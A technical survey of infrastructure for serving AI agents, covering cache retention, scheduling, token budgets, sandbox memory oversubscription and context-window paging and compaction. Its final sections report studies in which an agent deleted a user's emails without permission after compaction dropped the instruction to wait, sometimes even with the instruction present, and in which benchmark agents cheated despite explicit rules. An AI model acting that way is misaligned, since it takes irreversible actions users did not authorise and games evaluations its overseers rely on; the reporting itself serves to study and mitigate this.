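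The gains depend heavily on load, because a better policy can improve little when everything fits in memory. With 20 agents and the model that had the most room for caches, MORI was at most 1% ahead of the best alternative on one collection of sessions and 8% ahead on the other.

Continuum performed poorly in both 2026 comparisons, but for apparently opposite reasons. Jaiswal and colleagues blame excessive retention. Continuum's median time to first token was similar to TripleKV's or better, but agents without retained caches waited so long that its average queueing delay was up to 15 times TripleKV's. Xia and colleagues found that Continuum rarely retained caches. It kept them for 6% to 36% of tool calls in one collection of records and for 1% to 2% in the other, which lacked tool names. The two groups used different workloads and different versions of the software, so their results don't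 establish a general ranking. Poor tuning by a rival is unlikely to explain the MORI result, since Continuum's and ThunderAgent's lead authors also co-wrote MORI.

TripleKV's advantage may be smaller on machines with more memory. Jaiswal and colleagues limited the host-memory cache to 64 GiB to imitate a busy server, and a larger cache would leave fewer SSD reads to hide.

All four systems need information about which calls belong together, which ordinary serving engines don't receive. TripleKV's predictor runs in the agent's runtime, which sends the engine a loading request during each tool call. According to Xia and colleagues, vLLM lists hints of this kind as future work. A runtime that uses a provider's hosted model can keep its prompts stable, but the provider decides how long to keep the cache.

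### Fairness and starvation

An efficient scheduling rule can leave some agents waiting a very long time. In Xia and colleagues' tests, SGLang, another serving engine, served the requests with the longest cached prefixes first. This saves computation, but an agent that loses its cache goes to the back of the queue. In one test, 90% of the requests with cached prefixes got their first token within 15 seconds, but the 90th percentile for all requests was 1,488 seconds, almost 25 minutes.

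Autellix could starve long tasks in a similar way, because new tasks that have used less model time keep arriving. To prevent this, it compares each task's total waiting time with its total running time. When the ratio of waiting to running time reaches a threshold, the task's waiting call moves to the highest-priority queue. If the threshold were 3, a task that had run for 20 seconds would move up after waiting for 60. A lower threshold protects long tasks better but delays more short ones.

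These rules are fair to tasks but not necessarily to users. Under Autellix, a user who splits a job into ten separate tasks starts each one with an empty usage record. Parallel calls within one task share a record, which removes the advantage if the runtime labels the calls correctly. But Luo and colleagues say their prototype doesn't prevent users from modifying the client software that adds the labels. MORI gives each sub-agent its own identifier, so an agent that starts many sub-agents has more entries in the ranking. To give customers equal shares, an operator would have to add up usage by account and attach the account's identity outside the agent's control.

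### Token budgets

A scheduler controls when an agent's calls run, and a token budget limits how many tokens the agent can use in total. *Agent libOS*, for example, has budgets for model calls.

Because tokens cost money, a token budget works differently from a limit on processor time. A process that uses up its CPU share can continue in the next period, but an agent that reaches its token budget has to stop, perhaps with the task almost done, and the money already spent may be wasted. A runtime can reduce this waste by reserving enough tokens for a final call in which the agent records its progress. A rate limit, such as a maximum number of tokens per minute, is more like a CPU share because it delays the agent without limiting total spending.

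Sub-agents make budgets harder to enforce. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens left and two of its sub-agents each start a call that could use 80,000. If the runtime checks the balance separately for each call, both pass, and together they could exceed the budget by 60,000. The runtime instead has to reserve the most tokens each call could use before it starts, in a single step that no other call can interrupt, and return the unused tokens afterward. A parent could also divide its budget among its sub-agents when it starts them, though one might then run out while another still has tokens left.

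It is also unclear which tokens a budget should count. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, examined 857 production sessions and found that 93.5% of input tokens came from a cache. A budget that counts every token equally would treat these as if the model had processed them from scratch, but leaving them out would ignore the resources they still use.

Weighting each kind of token by its price is the sensible way to control the bill, but it doesn't measure an agent's share of the GPU. An agent waiting ten minutes for a test suite uses no tokens, yet it may be holding 13 GB of GPU memory that other agents need. Continuum's formula, which multiplies memory by time, would count that use. Neither measure includes the host processor time and memory that the test suite uses.

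## Sharing CPU and memory among sandboxes

When an agent runs a test suite, the work moves from the GPU to the host that holds the agent's sandbox. An operator running many agents on that host has to decide how much CPU and memory to promise each sandbox. Oversubscription means promising more in total than the host has, expecting that the sandboxes will not all use their full share at once.

### What a coding agent uses

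In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured Claude Code on software tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark. They ran 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 144 runs had its own container with no resource limits.

Work outside the model took 55–60% of the total time. Start-up, which consists of preparing the container and launching the agent, took 31–48% of the total, and tools took 13–24%. The container images averaged 3.5 GB, which made them slow to prepare. An operator who prepares containers in advance would see a smaller share of time go to start-up.

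Claude Code needed about 185 MB of memory while no tool was running. Running tests or installing packages typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, in bursts of only one or two seconds. The most extreme run, on a medical-imaging library, averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average. With Haiku, 98.5% of the bursts above 300 MB occurred during tool calls, compared with 67.3% with GLM.

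CPU use averaged only 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so a host usually runs out of memory first.

### Why a single limit doesn't work

Suppose a host has 128 GB of memory. It can hold 32 agents if the operator reserves 4 GB for each agent's peak, or 64 if the peak is 2 GB. But when all 64 are idle, they need only about 12 GB (64 × 185 MB). At Haiku's average CPU use, the 64 agents would occupy only about 8 of the 24 cores on the machine that Zheng and colleagues used.

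Operators usually set such limits with a cgroup, the Linux mechanism that meters and limits the CPU and memory of a group of processes. For the medical-imaging run, a limit at the peak of 4,060 MB would leave 93% of the memory unused on average, while a limit at the average of 264 MB would end the run at the first large burst. When a cgroup reaches its hard limit and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process in that cgroup.

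Zheng and colleagues argue that killing an agent is unusually damaging because it destroys the conversation and a new run may take different steps. In three runs of one task, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. Less is lost if the runtime keeps the session's record outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's hosted service does, but a new sandbox still has to start.

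The deployed agents that Li, Huang and colleagues studied have no per-task memory limits, so the only safeguard is the host's out-of-memory killer. It chooses which process to kill by machine-wide rules and could stop an agent halfway through an action, though the researchers did not trigger it in their experiments.

Oversubscription works well if bursts are rare and independent. With 200 agents on the 128 GB host, the idle baselines take 37 GB. The remaining 91 GB is enough for 23 agents to burst to 4 GB each at the same time. If each agent bursts 2% of the time, an average of four burst at once, and the host would almost never run out of memory.

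But bursts may not be independent. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that a single training or evaluation job at DeepSeek can request 32,000 sandboxes within a short period. Agents that start similar tasks together may also run their tests together. If all 200 agents in the example did so, they would need 800 GB.

### AgentCgroup: a limit for each tool call

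A typical Git command in Zheng and colleagues' measurements added 13.5 MB of memory, while the largest 5% of test runs with Haiku added at least 518 MB. AgentCgroup therefore gives each shell command its own limit:

1. Before running a command, the agent can state its expected need in an environment variable, such as `memory:high` for a test suite.
2. A wrapper around the shell creates a temporary cgroup for the command, inside the agent's larger one, and uses the hint to set a soft memory limit.
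3. If the command exceeds the soft limit, the kernel slows its requests for more memory. A hard limit can still end the command.
4. If memory runs short, AgentCgroup slows low-priority work and then freezes it, to avoid killing it.
5. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and removes the cgroup. If the command ran out of memory, the wrapper adds a message to the error output with the peak and a suggestion to reduce the scope. The model can then try something smaller, such as running only some of the tests.

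AgentCgroup enforces the limits with eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small, checked programs into the kernel. Zheng and colleagues say a monitor outside the kernel takes tens of milliseconds to react, by which time a burst may be over. That seems overstated for bursts of one or two seconds, but they also saw memory grow by up to 3 GB per second. At that rate, a command could take another 150 MB during a 50-millisecond delay, which might exhaust a nearly full host.

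The evaluation was small, replaying the memory use of one high-priority and two low-priority agents at 50 times normal speed. Their peaks added up to 1,233 MB. With 1,100 MB available, ordinary Linux killed one low-priority process, while AgentCgroup let all three agents finish. With 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup cut the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority agent's memory requests from 71 to 50 milliseconds, or 29%.

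The 29% figure applies to individual memory requests, not to total task time. The replay also ran without a model, so it couldn't test whether agents give accurate hints or make good use of the feedback. The prototype depends on kernel changes that Linux developers had not yet accepted.

### Tool-call fidelity

Slowing a command may be acceptable if only its output matters, but some agents run programs to measure how fast the programs are. Suppose an agent rewrites a program and cuts its run time on eight cores from 10 seconds to 8. If other sandboxes are using some of those cores during the test, the new version might take 12 seconds, and the agent would discard the improvement.

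*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines tool-call fidelity as a sandbox's ability to preserve the execution times and results that tool calls have when they run with their configured resources and no competition from other sandboxes. Its experiments measure fidelity as the fraction of calls that run less than 10% over their reference time, which is the slowest of five replays without competition. The measure includes only calls with a reference time of at least one second, and it would not detect a wrong result that arrived on time.

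### How TideSand protects timing

TideSand is a sandbox system that delays shell commands through a proxy between the agent and its model. When the model outputs a command, the proxy holds it until the host has enough free CPU and memory bandwidth. File reads and edits skip the CPU queue. Because a held command hasn't started, the wait doesn't affect its measured running time and appears to the agent only as a slower model response. The wait can still make the agent miss a deadline for the whole task.

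To decide how many cores a command needs, let

- *L* be the sandbox's CPU limit;
- *d* be its predicted demand, the highest smoothed peak among its last three heavy calls;
- *g* be its background use between calls.

TideSand reserves *r* cores:

*r* = *L* if *d* ≥ *L*/2, and otherwise *r* = max(*d*, *g*)

For a sandbox with an eight-core limit and little background use, the system reserves three cores when it predicts a demand of three. When it predicts five, it reserves all eight, because a parallel program might have used all eight without competition for the CPU.

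TideSand releases the command when

*U* + *P* + *r* ≤ 0.7*C*

Here *C* is the number of cores on the host and *U* is the measured use of all sandboxes. *P* is the part of recent reservations that does not yet appear in the measurements. On a host with 56 cores, the ceiling is 39.2 cores. If *U* is 30 and *P* is 4, a three-core command can start but an eight-core command has to wait. Without *P*, several commands could start at once because the same idle cores would be counted as free for each of them.

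The oldest waiting command runs first, but if it doesn't fit, a smaller one can go ahead of it. The paper describes no limit on how often this can happen, so a large command might wait a long time on a busy host.

Memory needs a different method, because an idle sandbox still occupies it. When memory use passes 90%, TideSand picks sandboxes that are waiting for the model, starting with the largest, and has the kernel move 80% of their resident memory to disk. When the model outputs the next tool call, TideSand holds the call and starts loading the memory back.

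Predictions can be wrong, so TideSand can also undo a call. For some calls it expects to be heavy, it saves the sandbox's processes and files while the model is still producing its answer. If CPU use or memory traffic stays above 85% of the host's capacity for three seconds, TideSand stops some of these calls, restores the saved state and reruns them when the host has room. In the tests, it saved state for fewer than 3% of calls and rolled back fewer than 0.5%. A rollback can't retract a request a command has already sent to an outside server, so rerunning the command might submit the same job twice.

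### TideSand's results

Li, Li and colleagues recorded agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three benchmarks, then replayed the recordings with real commands. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, which starts a sandbox only if its full configured CPU and memory are free.

Strict reservation is easy to beat on throughput. In one set of runs, it left the host's CPU 77% idle on average over six hours. Simple overcommitment, which starts a sandbox whenever measured use is below a threshold and then leaves it alone, is a stronger baseline. At similar throughput, TideSand's fidelity was 7–44% higher than the competing policies'. The difference was smallest on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where calls were short and rarely overloaded the host.

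The clearest evidence that this matters comes from AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up algorithms. The researchers scored the same finished solutions to 32 tasks under each policy. Compared with strict reservation, overcommitment raised scores by an average of 77%, while TideSand lowered them by an average of 4%. The paper bases its claim of a 19-fold smaller error on these averages.

Averages are a poor measure here because increases and decreases cancel out, but the standard deviations support the same conclusion. They were 278% with overcommitment and 14% with TideSand. The paper calls TideSand's error "almost indistinguishable" from the difference between two strict runs, which overstates the similarity because the strict runs had a standard deviation of only 5%.

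When each component was tested alone on AlgoTune, delaying calls provided most of the benefit, coming close to the full system but with lower throughput. Swapping and rollback were each only slightly better than overcommitment.

The researchers also tested a version of AgentCgroup. Its throughput was roughly equal to that of the most permissive overcommitment policy, and its fidelity was between 52% and 84%. But their version could not create a separate cgroup for each command and simulated the agent's response to feedback, so the result is weak evidence of how the original design would perform.

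### Reclaiming memory between tool calls

*TideSand* describes AgentZip, which compresses sandbox memory while the model is working and restores pages before the agent needs them. Many sandboxes start from the same template and contain much of the same data, which AgentZip uses to compress their memory. Compression probably works best when many agents have similar environments.

*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's conversation in an outside controller and its files in persistent storage, so it can delete the whole sandbox after one action and build another for the next. Deleting the sandbox is safe only if nothing the agent needs exists solely in a running process, such as a development server or an open shell. TenonAgent checks this with fixed rules and keeps the sandbox if it can't confirm that deletion is safe.

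What TenonAgent does next depends on how much memory is left:

- In the green state, there is ample memory, and it keeps most idle sandboxes ready for use.
- In the yellow state, the margin is shrinking. It deletes idle sandboxes that can safely restart, beginning with the largest, and limits how many active ones can grow at once.
- In the red state, little memory remains. It starts no new actions and lets at most one sandbox with growing memory run at a time.

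It enforces the limits on memory growth by withholding CPU time, since a program that isn't running can't request more memory. This doesn't free the memory a program already has. Withholding CPU time also changes how long a command takes, so it is a poor choice for agents that measure speed.

TenonAgent also predicts an action's memory use before starting it. The amount it counts against the budget is

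(1 − *α*) × predicted average + *α* × predicted peak

where *α* is the fraction of the budget that other actions have already claimed. If an action's predicted average is 300 MB and its predicted peak is 1,500 MB, it counts as 300 MB on an empty host, 900 MB when half the budget is taken and 1,500 MB when the budget is full. TenonAgent therefore relies on peaks not coinciding when there is room for error, and becomes more cautious as the room disappears.

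On a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory, TenonAgent finished a batch of scientific tasks in 7.9 minutes. Without controls, the same batch took 43.4 minutes, largely because agents ran out of memory or time and had to restart. On a machine with 16 GB, TenonAgent finished a different workload in 9.3 minutes, against 9.6 without controls, so the benefit depends on memory being scarce. AgentCgroup took 293.4 minutes on the scientific batch, 37 times as long as TenonAgent, though this comparison again comes from the designers of a competing system.

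Zhang and colleagues report that every task succeeded in bursts with an oversubscription ratio of up to 8.6. This ratio is the total peak memory of all tasks submitted over ten seconds, divided by the host's memory. Some of those tasks were queued, so the host did not run tasks needing 8.6 times its memory at once.

DSec is DeepSeek's production system for training and evaluating agents. A group of about 160 machines runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once with roughly 250 TB of memory, or about 660 MB per sandbox. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training the model of that name raised demand to millions of simultaneous sandboxes.

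DSec saves memory in three main ways. Small virtual machines on one host often read the same files, and the host and each guest normally keep their own copies in memory. DSec lets the guests share the host's copy, which reduced peak memory use by 40.2% in a test. It also frees file data that a guest hasn't touched for a while and returns the space to the host. This reduced memory use over time by 21.2% but barely changed the peak. When a training job loses its GPUs to another job, DSec pauses its sandboxes and moves their memory to storage until the job resumes.

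| System | What it reclaims | When |
|---|---|---|
| TideSand | Most of a waiting sandbox's memory, by moving it to disk | During model calls, if the host is over 90% full |
| AgentZip | Memory that it can compress | During model calls |
| TenonAgent | The whole sandbox, if it can safely restart | Between actions, mainly when memory is short |
| DSec | Duplicate and unused file data; the memory of paused sandboxes | While sandboxes run; when training stops |

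Operators have good reason to reclaim memory during model calls. In an experiment in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), moving sandboxes out of memory during long model calls cut average memory use by a factor of 4.6 and added at most 0.5% to latency. Peak use fell by a factor of only 2.1, and the peak matters more to operators who have to buy enough memory to cover it.

Choosing the right memory to move is harder. *Tide* (2026) points out that a host classifies a virtual machine's memory by how often the guest uses it. Frequency of use doesn't distinguish an idle agent's memory, which the agent will need again, from the memory of a finished test run. The host may therefore waste time writing the finished test's memory to disk.

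CPU time is easier to take back than memory, but sandboxes that share it still slow each other down. DSec gives priority to agents with strict time limits, such as one that plays chess, and keeps lower-priority work from sharing a physical core with them. When other work used half the machine's capacity, the chess agent's steps took 45.2% longer without these protections and 17.3% longer with them. The 17.3% slowdown still exceeds the 10% limit in TideSand's fidelity measure.

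Commercial providers also oversubscribe. According to Li, Li and colleagues, E2B allocates physical memory only when a sandbox first uses it, and Modal guarantees each sandbox some CPU and lets it use more when there is spare capacity.

### The growing share of the bill

Sandboxes make up a larger share of an agent's total cost as models get cheaper. Li, Li and colleagues calculated the cost of running three OpenAI models at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0, leaving out tasks that needed a GPU. CPU and memory accounted for 16.4% of the total with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna.

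Token prices can explain most of the difference in sandbox share between Sol and Luna. Luna's tokens cost one-twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol's. If Sol's token bill fell by that factor and nothing else changed, its sandbox share would rise from 16.4% to about 80%, close to Luna's. The share would be lower if the operator packed more sandboxes onto each host.

The paper also reports that the price of models scoring at least 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell roughly 40-fold, from $4.50 per million tokens for models released in November 2025 to $0.111 for those released in July 2026. Prices for rented CPU and memory stayed about the same. The July model scored only 50.2%, compared with 73.9% for the November model, but the paper's data also include an August model that scored 84.3% and cost $0.119, so the trend doesn't depend on accepting a weaker model.

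### When an agent misstates its needs

An agent often can't determine how much memory a command will use. Li, Huang and colleagues found that today's agents have no tool that reports memory use, so a model has to guess from the command.

If an AgentCgroup agent underestimates the resources a command needs, the kernel slows or kills the command, and the feedback lets the model try to correct the mistake. This takes time, and a killed command may leave its work half done. An agent can avoid this problem by always asking for a high limit, and the hint system does nothing to discourage that. Each agent's overall cgroup still caps its use, but on an oversubscribed host those caps can add up to more memory than the host has. The operator could charge each agent for its measured use, which the wrapper already records.

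DSec has less need for accurate requests because it admits new sandboxes according to the host's current load. About 90% of its sandboxes use no more than 5% of their requested CPU on average, so strict reservation would leave most of the requested CPU idle. DSec also lets agents create sub-projects with their own quotas, which can't exceed the parent's.

TideSand and TenonAgent predict demand instead of asking the agent, and their predictions can fail when an agent changes what it is doing. If a sandbox's last three heavy calls needed few resources and the next is a full build, TideSand reserves too little. It also saves a checkpoint only for calls that reserve at least half their CPU limit, so it probably couldn't roll back the build and would have to stop other work. TenonAgent's predictor missed 17.1% of the actions that used more than 1 GiB.

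Some mistakes involve a resource that the scheduler doesn't track. One agent at DeepSeek ran `yes`, a Unix command that prints the same line until something stops it. DSec was saving the output so users could retrieve it later, and the file grew to tens of gigabytes. The command needs almost no memory, so a memory limit would not have stopped it.

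## The context window as main memory

When a host runs short of memory, it can move an idle sandbox's memory to disk and later load back exactly the same bytes. An agent's context window also fills up, and the runtime has to choose what to remove. Some removal methods are reversible, but others lose information permanently.

### MemGPT: the model moves its own data

In *MemGPT* (2023), Packer, Wooders and colleagues treated the window as main memory and databases outside it as disk. Their system divides the model's input into three parts:

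- The *system instructions* explain the levels of memory and the functions for using them. They never change.
- The *working context* is a block of fixed size for important facts, such as the user's preferences. The model edits it by calling functions.
- The *message queue* holds recent messages and function results. Its first entry is a summary of older messages that no longer fit.

Outside the window, recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage holds other text, such as documents. A conventional program, the queue manager, controls what stays in the queue:

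1. It adds each new message to the queue, sends the whole input to the model, and saves the message and the model's output in recall storage.
2. When the input reaches a first limit, such as 70% of the window, it inserts a warning. The model can then copy important facts into the working context or archival storage.
3. At a second limit, such as 100%, it removes enough messages to free about half the window. A new summary, made from the old one and the removed messages, takes their place.
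4. If the model needs a removed message later, it calls a search function. The results arrive a page at a time so that they don't overflow the window.

The model can also request another turn as soon as a function finishes, which lets it search several times before it answers.

An ordinary program doesn't have to manage paging, but in MemGPT the model has to choose what to save and when to search, so the system depends on how well the model does this. MemGPT did noticeably worse on document tasks with GPT-3.5, which was poor at calling functions.

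### MemGPT's tests and the arrival of longer windows

Packer and colleagues asked models about details from five earlier chats. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly on its own and 92.5% with MemGPT. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 93.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 38.7% to 66.9%.

The models without MemGPT received only a summary of the chats, although the full text would probably have fit. Each chat had about a dozen messages. At the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five chats total about 3,000 tokens, and GPT-4's window held 8,192. So the test shows that searching the original chats works better than relying on a summary, but it didn't compare paging with a window that held the full text.

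In a test with Wikipedia articles, MemGPT's accuracy held steady as the number of documents grew, because it could keep searching, but it often stopped before it reached the right article. Another test used 140 pairs of random identifiers, in which looking up one identifier could lead to another. GPT-4 alone scored zero once the chain had three extra links, while MemGPT with GPT-4 handled four extra links. The pairs totaled roughly 8,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's window, so MemGPT's advantage came largely from doing one lookup at a time.

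Context windows have since grown to about a million tokens, and the five chats would fill 0.3% of one. The original case for MemGPT has mostly disappeared for conversations of that length. But agents produce far more text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that single runs on two recent benchmarks average several hundred thousand tokens. A long input also costs more, and models tend to use it less well.

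Leaving memory management to the model still carries a risk. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested complete memory systems on a task that alternates between storing and recalling values. Letta, the product that grew out of MemGPT, scored 37%. A simple rule that discarded the oldest values scored 81.1%, and a system with forced paging and no storage limit scored 100%. The systems had different amounts of storage, so these scores don't rank the designs fairly.

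### Demand paging for a coding agent

Demand paging loads a page only when a program tries to use it. Mason applied this idea to Claude Code with Pichay, a proxy between the agent and the model's provider. Pichay shortens the conversation the agent sends with each call, while the agent keeps the full copy.

- A *page* is a tool result that the agent can request again by name, typically the contents of a file.
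- An *eviction* replaces a page with a short marker that gives the file's path and size and tells the model to reread the file if necessary. Pichay evicts results that are more than four user turns old and larger than 500 bytes.
- A *fault* occurs when the model repeats a tool call whose result Pichay has evicted.
- A *pin* keeps a page in the window after a fault, until the file changes.

Pichay also removes old output from shell commands and searches. Mason calls this garbage collection because such output has no stable name that the model could use to request it.

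In his 857 recorded sessions, all from one user, tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation by size. He estimates that 21.8% of all input tokens were avoidable. About half of these were definitions of tools that the agent never used, and evicting old files would not remove them.

Mason then replayed 29 recorded sessions and simulated 1.39 million evictions. Only 354 caused a fault, a rate of 0.0254%. This rate is much too optimistic as a forecast because, in a recording, the model usually still had the file in its window and so had little reason to read it again. The total also includes garbage collection, which can't cause a fault by Mason's definition.

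Fault rates were far higher in two live sessions. In an ordinary coding session, Pichay evicted four files and the model requested one of them again, which counts as a fault. The free share of the window rose from 7% to 43%. In the other session, which lasted 681 turns, 680 evictions led to 659 faults, and the session ended when the agent reached the provider's rate limit.

The savings can still be large when faults are rare. Over one live session of 88 turns, Pichay cut total input from 8.6 million tokens to 4.8 million. Mason also generated replies for 18 recorded sessions with and without old tool results in the context. Three language models acting as judges rated the replies from the shortened context better in 37% of their verdicts and those from the full context better in 28%, with the rest ties. But in two sessions, the shortened context led to an empty reply because the user's message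 referred to a removed result without naming it.

### The working set and Belady's rule

A program's working set is the set of pages it has used recently. Page faults are rare as long as the working set fits in memory, but when it doesn't fit, the system thrashes, spending more effort moving pages than doing useful work. Mason's long session thrashed during planning, when the agent kept cycling through the same seven files.

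Suppose an agent reads seven files in a repeating cycle, the window has room for six, and the runtime always evicts the oldest. By the time the agent returns to a file, the runtime has just removed it, so every read causes a fault. Belady's rule, which evicts the page whose next use is furthest in the future, would cause a fault on only one read in six on the same cycle.

Belady's rule requires knowing future requests in advance, which is impossible in a running system, so it is used after the fact to evaluate practical rules. *Neural Paging* (2026) points out that the proof that the rule minimizes faults assumes a fixed sequence of requests, but what an agent reads next depends on what is in its context.

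*Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (Liu, 2026) measured the gap using GPT-4o-mini. The window held five pages of conversation, and the model could request the others. A question counted as correct if the page it needed was still in the window or the model requested it.

| Evict first | Synthetic conversations | LoCoMo conversations |
|---|---|---|
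| The oldest page | 73.4% | 41.7% |
| The least recently used page | 68.6% | 52.8% |
| The least often used page | 65.6% | 58.1% |
| The page needed furthest in the future (Belady) | 87.7% | 66.0% |

The synthetic conversations moved steadily from topic to topic, so old pages were safe to remove, but in LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, speakers kept returning to earlier subjects. With DeepSeek-v3.2, a stronger model, Belady's lead on the synthetic conversations shrank from 14.3 points to 4.7.

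Keeping the most recently used results, the rule that AIOS uses, can fail even when memory has room for every result the agent needs. Mehrotra and colleagues gave agents a task in which each step used two of the previous 16 results, and the memory could hold 16. Accuracy was 93.4% when the memory kept the 16 newest results, but 41.0% when it kept the 16 most recently used. Presumably, using a result just before it fell outside the previous 16 kept it in memory and pushed out one that later steps still needed.

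Leaving a page in a computer's memory takes no extra work, but every token in an agent's context counts as input again at every call. In Mason's example, keeping a 5,000-token file for 20 calls uses 100,000 input tokens, while rereading it once uses 5,000. Under his basic formula, the system therefore evicts any page that the agent won't need within the next turn.

That is too aggressive when the provider caches the conversation. Suppose a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. Keeping the 5,000-token file in context then costs the equivalent of 500 new tokens per call. If the context is 100,000 tokens long, a fault costs the equivalent of 15,000 new tokens, with 5,000 for reloading the file and 10,000 for an extra model call over the existing context. Eviction therefore saves money only if the agent won't need the file for more than 30 calls. Mason also argues that a runtime should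 evict more cautiously as the context grows, because each fault becomes more expensive.

### Masking or summarizing

Masking replaces old tool output with a placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning and tool calls. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summarizing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Masking removed output more than ten turns old, while summarizing condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per attempt.

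| Model | Nothing removed | Masking | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

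Both methods cut costs by about half in most cases, and masking was the cheapest in four of the five. Both lowered the solve rate for Gemini with thinking, but neither clearly changed it in the other cases. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost, partly because each one covered new text that wasn't cached. Agents with summaries also tended to work for longer. Gemini without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking, perhaps because a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

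Masking only slows the growth of the context, so a long enough run still overflows the window. Lindenbauer and colleagues therefore masked first and summarized much later. On 50 of the problems, this combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

Masking suits coding agents because tool output makes up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, but the number of turns of output to keep needs tuning. Keeping ten worked in one runtime but badly hurt performance in OpenHands, where masking matched summarizing only after the researchers raised the number to 58.

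Salle and colleagues tested newer models on longer tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. The runtime compacted the context into a summary when it reached a set length, which they varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 on paper reproduction with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with compaction at 260,000 or more.

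None of the other methods Salle and colleagues tried, including masking, clearly beat having the model summarize its own work. Some did worse with particular models. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on paper reproduction fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's did not clearly change. The researchers used only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting, so they could have missed small differences.

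### One session that overflows

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had an agent review an inbox and suggest emails to delete. The user added, "don't act until I tell you to". The runtime compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. The token counts below are invented to illustrate such a session.

| Part of the input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | 6,000 | 6,000 |
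| User's messages | 500 | 0 |
| Emails and other tool results | 82,000 | 0 |
| Agent's reasoning and tool calls | 12,500 | 0 |
| Summary | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 8,000 |

If we again assume that cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, rereading the old text before compaction costs as much as 10,100 new tokens per call. Compaction changes everything after the first 6,000 tokens, so the summary costs full price on the next call, and the total is equivalent to 2,600 new tokens. This falls to 800 on later calls, when the summary is cached too.

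Writing the summary also adds a cost. If the runtime appends the summary request to the existing conversation, reading the history from the cache costs 10,100, and the savings from compaction cover that by the second call. If the runtime sends the history in a new prompt, reading it costs 101,000, and the savings don't cover that until the twelfth call. Both figures exclude the price of the summary's own tokens.

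A small edit can be less cost-effective than full compaction. Suppose the runtime removes one 5,000-token email that starts 20,000 tokens into the conversation. The 76,000 tokens after it no longer follow the same text, so the model must reprocess them, at an extra cost of 68,400. The removal saves 500 per call, so it takes 137 calls to recover the extra cost. Mason observed this when Pichay condensed 12 early turns into one sentence. The share of input read from the cache fell from 100% to 25% for one turn, and the model reprocessed about 105,000 tokens. He recommends making such changes in batches. Masking with a short window is less affected because it changes only text near the end of the conversation.

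In this session, the summary describes the task as deleting promotional emails and leaves out the instruction to wait. When the user types "continue", the agent deletes the emails. Wang and colleagues ran 100 such sessions with gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was in its context window.

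### How often summaries lose instructions

Wang and colleagues found that, across their larger tests, summaries and other shortened contexts kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Salle and colleagues found a rate of 81% in 44 real coding sessions. The gap could be because Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and inserted their instructions into long conversations about other things, where a summarizer could easily treat an isolated sentence as unimportant.

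In the real sessions, summaries still often dropped some kinds of instruction. They lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can recover many requirements by looking at the code it has written, but nothing in a file shows that the agent was told not to touch it.

Losses also accumulate, because each summary builds on the last. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, which had three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the model was prompted to include constraints that should persist. Benchmark scores can fail to reflect these omissions at all, since they mostly measure whether the agent finished the work. The agents in these runs began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain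 why they started.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to handle standing instructions separately from summarization. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any standing instructions to a list, which the runtime attaches to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions. In multiple-choice tests of what the model would do next, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

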